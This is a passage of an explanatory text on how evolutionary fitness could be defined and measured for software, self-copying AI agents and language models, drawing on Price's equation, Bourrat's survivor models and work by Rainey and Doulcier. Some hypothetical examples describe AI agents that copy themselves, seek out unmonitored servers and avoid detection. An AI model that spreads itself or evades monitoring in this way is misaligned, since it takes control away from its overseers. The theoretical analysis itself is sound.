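A growth rate also has to be the growth of something. For a bacterium the choice is easy, because the cell is at once the thing that stores the instructions, the thing that runs them and the thing that divides. In software these can come apart. Here is how two variants of a program might change over a month:

| What the investigator counts | Variant A | Variant B |
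|---|---|---|
| Stored files | 1,000 to 3,000 (×3) | 1,000 to 1,000 (×1) |
| Running instances | 200 to 200 (×1) | 200 to 400 (×2) |
| Processor-hours per day | 1,600 to 4,000 (×2.5) | 1,600 to 2,400 (×1.5) |

A ranks higher by files and computing time, while B ranks higher by instances. Each instance of A now runs 20 hours a day, up from eight, and each instance of B runs six, down from eight. These figures are all correct, but together they do not show which variant is fitter.

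What to count depends on how the program gets copied. An investigator should count the units that pass on the difference between the variants and whose number determines how many more there will be. For agents that copy their own files, those units are running instances, because a backup makes no copies until somebody starts it. Variant B is fitter by this measure.

Under the same rule, the offspring of a hosted model are the later versions that developers build from it. The company starts thousands of instances from one stored version, but none of them leaves descendants, so the number of instances measures demand for the model rather than its reproduction. For a model that anyone can download, the offspring are the files that people modify and publish again, so a download that nobody opens does not count.

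Computing time is a resource, not a measure of offspring. If fitness were measured by processor time, Tierra's parasites and hosts would have been equally fit when they got equal turns, even though the shorter parasites made more copies. Harris could treat computing power as fitness only because his model assumes that the two are correlated.

A designer's fitness score can stand in for realised fitness only if it alone determines how many copies each candidate leaves. In the archive of coding agents, the rule for choosing parents also favoured agents with few children, so the score alone did not determine how many copies each agent left.

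A score may be only a rough measure of fitness even if it fully determines copying. If a designer copies the ten best of 100 candidates once each, candidates scoring 95 and 80 may both have a realised fitness of 1, while one scoring 79 has a realised fitness of zero. If the designer instead allots copies in proportion to scores, a candidate scoring 80 gets twice as many copies as one scoring 40, so the score measures relative fitness.

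Price's scatter diagram can be used to check the score. When the score is plotted in place of the trait, the points should lie close to a single rising line. If they are widely scattered, something other than the score is affecting what gets copied, such as users pasting a prompt to one another.

### Things that persist or change without offspring

Most beaches are largely quartz, although the granite they come from contains plenty of other minerals. The biologist Leigh Van Valen explained this as natural selection in the nonliving world. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains hardly change. The remaining grains therefore become more resistant to weathering on average, even though grains have no offspring.

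Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, treats this example as a challenge to the usual list of requirements for selection. A common formula for fitness, the chance of surviving multiplied by the number of offspring, also fails here because it gives every grain a fitness of zero, however long the grain lasts.

Bourrat uses "survivors" to mean things that can persist but not reproduce, and built six computer models that start from them. In the simplest, 5,000 individuals each have a fixed chance of surviving each round, chosen at random between 0 and 99%. Because none of them reproduces, the population is bound to die out, but its make-up changes before then. If every value in that range is equally likely, about 410 individuals should remain after ten rounds, and the population's average chance of surviving a round should have risen from about 50% to 91%.

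The other five models introduce reproduction and heredity in stages.

| What the model adds | Result |
|---|---|
| One individual that produces offspring, none of which can reproduce | The population lasts longer but still dies out |
| One individual that passes the ability to reproduce to at most a fifth of its offspring | The population recovers, but the hardiest type levels off at about 5% |
| Offspring also inherit their parent's chance of survival | The hardiest type takes over |
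| Mutations that strengthen or weaken inheritance of the ability to reproduce | After about 100,000 rounds, nearly every individual can reproduce |
| Mutations that strengthen or weaken inheritance of the chance of survival | Inheritance becomes almost exact, and average survival then climbs to the maximum |

In the last two models, mutations were as likely to weaken inheritance as to strengthen it. Selection favored stronger inheritance because individuals whose offspring could also reproduce left more descendants. Bourrat concludes that reproduction and heredity are likely products of selection and that selection can begin without them.

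Others think the word "selection" is too strong here. Godfrey-Smith called it artificial to extend Darwin's theory to things that only persist. The philosopher Samir Okasha called the process weak selection and said it cannot produce adaptations. Bourrat replies that the charge of artificiality rests on history, since Darwin's theory was made with organisms in mind. He accepts most of Okasha's point. He says a population of things that only persist could in principle acquire a complex adaptation, but the lucky mutations required are so improbable that this will practically never happen.

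The models also don't explain how the first reproducer arose, because Bourrat simply assumed a mutation that produced it. They show how inheritance can improve once copying has begun, but not how a machine or program would come to copy itself.

Weak selection could still mislead someone who studies AI agents. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, none of which can copy itself, and half are hard to notice. If 95% of the hard-to-notice agents and 80% of the others survive each month, about 270 of the first group and 34 of the second remain after a year. The hard-to-notice share has risen from 50% to 89%. No agent has become harder to notice, but an inspector might think that the agents had evolved to avoid detection.

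Survivors and replicators can both be compared by their growth factor, which is the chance of surviving a period plus the expected number of new copies made in it. Without copying, this factor cannot exceed 1. A survivor with a 99% chance of surviving each month has a growth factor of 0.99. A replicator with only a 50% chance of surviving each month, but which makes an average of 0.6 copies a month, has a growth factor of 1.1. After 50 months, about 60% of the survivors are left, while the replicators have multiplied more than a hundredfold.

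Something can also change without offspring by being revised. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large language models as showing "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, and each update keeps earlier improvements. Rainey likens this to Lamarckian inheritance and calls it non-Darwinian because the models do not reproduce. They may still affect human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live, but in that case fitness is a property of the people, who do reproduce.

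Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%. If there is only one version before and one after, the whole gain falls in the transmission term of the Price equation, as it did when each agent left its notes to one successor. The model has become better at its task, but it can't be called fitter because there are no competing versions to compare it with.

But a company may have tried several updates before releasing one. Suppose engineers start with a model that is 70% accurate, make ten modified copies with an average accuracy of 72%, keep the best, at 80%, and delete the rest. Average accuracy rose two points through transmission, when the copies were modified, and another eight through selection, when all but the best were deleted. Customers see one model that improves by ten points, but inside the company there was a small population in which the winner had a fitness of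 1 and the other nine had a fitness of zero. Whether a revised system has a fitness therefore depends on whether rival versions existed at some stage, which public version numbers do not show.

### Does the fitness belong to the unit or to its source?

A broadcast machine cannot build anything without a transmitter, and a hosted agent cannot act without a company's model, but each can still have a fitness of its own because every propensity to reproduce depends on surroundings. Doulcier and colleagues compare this propensity to weight, which is a physical property even though it is a relation between an object and the Earth. Just as a virus has an expected number of offspring in a given kind of cell, a broadcast machine has an expected number under a given transmission.

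But the broadcast machine does not pass on the causes of its success, so its fitness does not predict how many machines its offspring will build. In the example with two transmitters, the streams of instructions caused the difference in growth, so the streams were the right things to compare.

A unit and its source can also form a larger unit if they stay together from one generation to the next. Rainey imagines a society in which every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. A stable rule for handing on the AI would be enough to give the person and AI together a line of descent, even if the AI never became part of human biology. He suggests that companies could become units in the same way. They vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in AI systems that people could copy into new settings with new staff,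 the company might have offspring that resembled it.

Agents that run on hosted models show why the rule of transmission matters. Suppose two sets of instructions, P and Q, give these rates of successful copying:

| | On model 1 | On model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions P | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Instructions Q | 40% | 50% | 45% |

If every copy stays with its parent's model, the combinations have lineages, and P on model 1 is the fittest of the four. If each copy is equally likely to end up on either model, the combinations break up in every generation. Then only the instructions have lineages, and P and Q are equally fit.

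This example also bears on the philosopher Marshall Abrams's proposal to state an organism's fitness separately for each set of circumstances it might meet. Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness*, argue that this can produce incompatible values and leave it undecided whether selection is occurring. With random assignment, P gains on Q among the agents on model 1 and loses to Q among those on model 2, but neither gains in the population as a whole. Anyone who claims that "selection favours P" therefore has to specify which of these populations they mean.

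Godfrey-Smith calls a case marginal when success depends on external factors. Takacs and Bourrat mention a related view from Bourrat's earlier work, that natural selection proper results from differences in individuals' intrinsic and unchanging properties. Both views are compatible with fitness always depending on the environment, because a trait can owe its value to the environment while a difference in success comes entirely from the trait. Spiegelman's RNA mutant had an advantage only when a certain substance was present, but both types were in the same mixture, so the difference in their success came from their own structure.

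Exchanging the environments of two variants can show whether the variants or their environments caused a difference in success. Suppose one of two identical agents lands on an unmonitored server and leaves 40 copies, while the other lands on a well-guarded server and leaves two. If they traded places, the numbers would be reversed, so the servers caused the difference. But an agent might have instructions to look for unmonitored servers, and then its good position would be partly due to those instructions. The experimenter should therefore assign only the starting places at random and let the agents move from there.

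On this test, agents that depend on a company's model are not necessarily a marginal case, because differences in their instructions can cause differences in their success even if they all use the same model. A better example of a marginal case is two equally good models, one of which a company makes the default in its app. People may run ten times as many instances of the default, but they would do the same for the other model if the company had chosen it.

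### How far ahead fitness can be forecast

Predictions about what AI systems will become usually concern many generations, but a fitness measured today may not hold for that long. Doulcier and colleagues show why with a game in which a die decides which of two biased coins to toss. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a player scores a point for each head. If the player rolls the die before every toss, the average score per toss approaches 0.5, so 0.5 is a sound long-term forecast. If the player rolls it only once, at the start, the average approaches either 0.9 or 0.1, even though the expected value is still 0.5.

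The single roll represents a permanent change in the environment, such as a factory darkening a forest where light and dark moths live. An average over light and dark forests then can't be used to predict anything about the moths in the actual forest.

The earlier example of two seed prompts works in the same way. Seed A spread better on the old model than on the new one, and seed B spread equally well on both. Averaged over the two models, both seeds have a reproduction number of 0.96. If the company alternated between the models, A would shrink to about 83% of its size per generation on average and B to 96%, so B would decline more slowly. But companies usually withdraw an old model for good, and no single number describes fitness both before and after the change.

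One might try to include every possible environment by averaging fitness over a very long time. In 2013, the philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey defined an individual's fitness in roughly this way, by considering all the lines of descent it could produce over an unlimited future. Takacs and Bourrat object that this figure is unlikely to match the differences that drive selection over the next one to 100 generations.

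Gouldian finches, for example, can have red or black heads. The aggressive red-headed birds do well when most of their neighbours are black-headed, but when red-headed birds become too common, their parenting suffers. Tierra's parasites also lost their advantage as they became common. Measurements of current success can still predict the next few generations accurately, even though the values keep changing.

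Mutation makes fitness measured over the very long run even less useful. If light moths can have dark descendants and vice versa, both kinds eventually have descendants of both colours, and their long-run growth rates become the same. Doulcier and colleagues give the extreme example of a mammal and a cyanobacterium. Over a period long enough for evolution to turn either one into the other, the starting organism would no longer matter, and every living thing would have the same fitness.

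How soon this happens depends on how accurately replicators are copied. If a copy has a 10% chance of switching between two equally successful types, only 55% of an individual's descendants belong to its own type after ten generations. Exact digital copying makes a type last much longer, which makes forecasting easier. Types change faster when systems redesign themselves, which makes forecasting harder. If any design could eventually lead to any other, Harris's lineage exponent would be the same for every program and could not be used to rank them.

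Doulcier and colleagues therefore recommend measuring fitness over an intermediate period, long enough to include recurring environments but too short for mutation to blur the differences between types. For longer forecasts, they favour adaptive dynamics, a family of methods for calculating which variant would succeed under present conditions, updating those conditions, and repeating the calculation.

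The length of a generation determines how useful a period of stable conditions is for measuring fitness. If agents copy themselves every three days and the model they depend on changes every six months, about 60 generations pass between changes. In that time, the ratio of a variant with a 5% advantage per generation to its rivals could grow almost 19-fold, so measuring fitness early would be useful. For the models themselves, a generation may last as long as the interval between releases. By the time a successor is ready, its rivals, its users and the tests that developers apply may all have changed, making the measurement out of date before anyone could use it.
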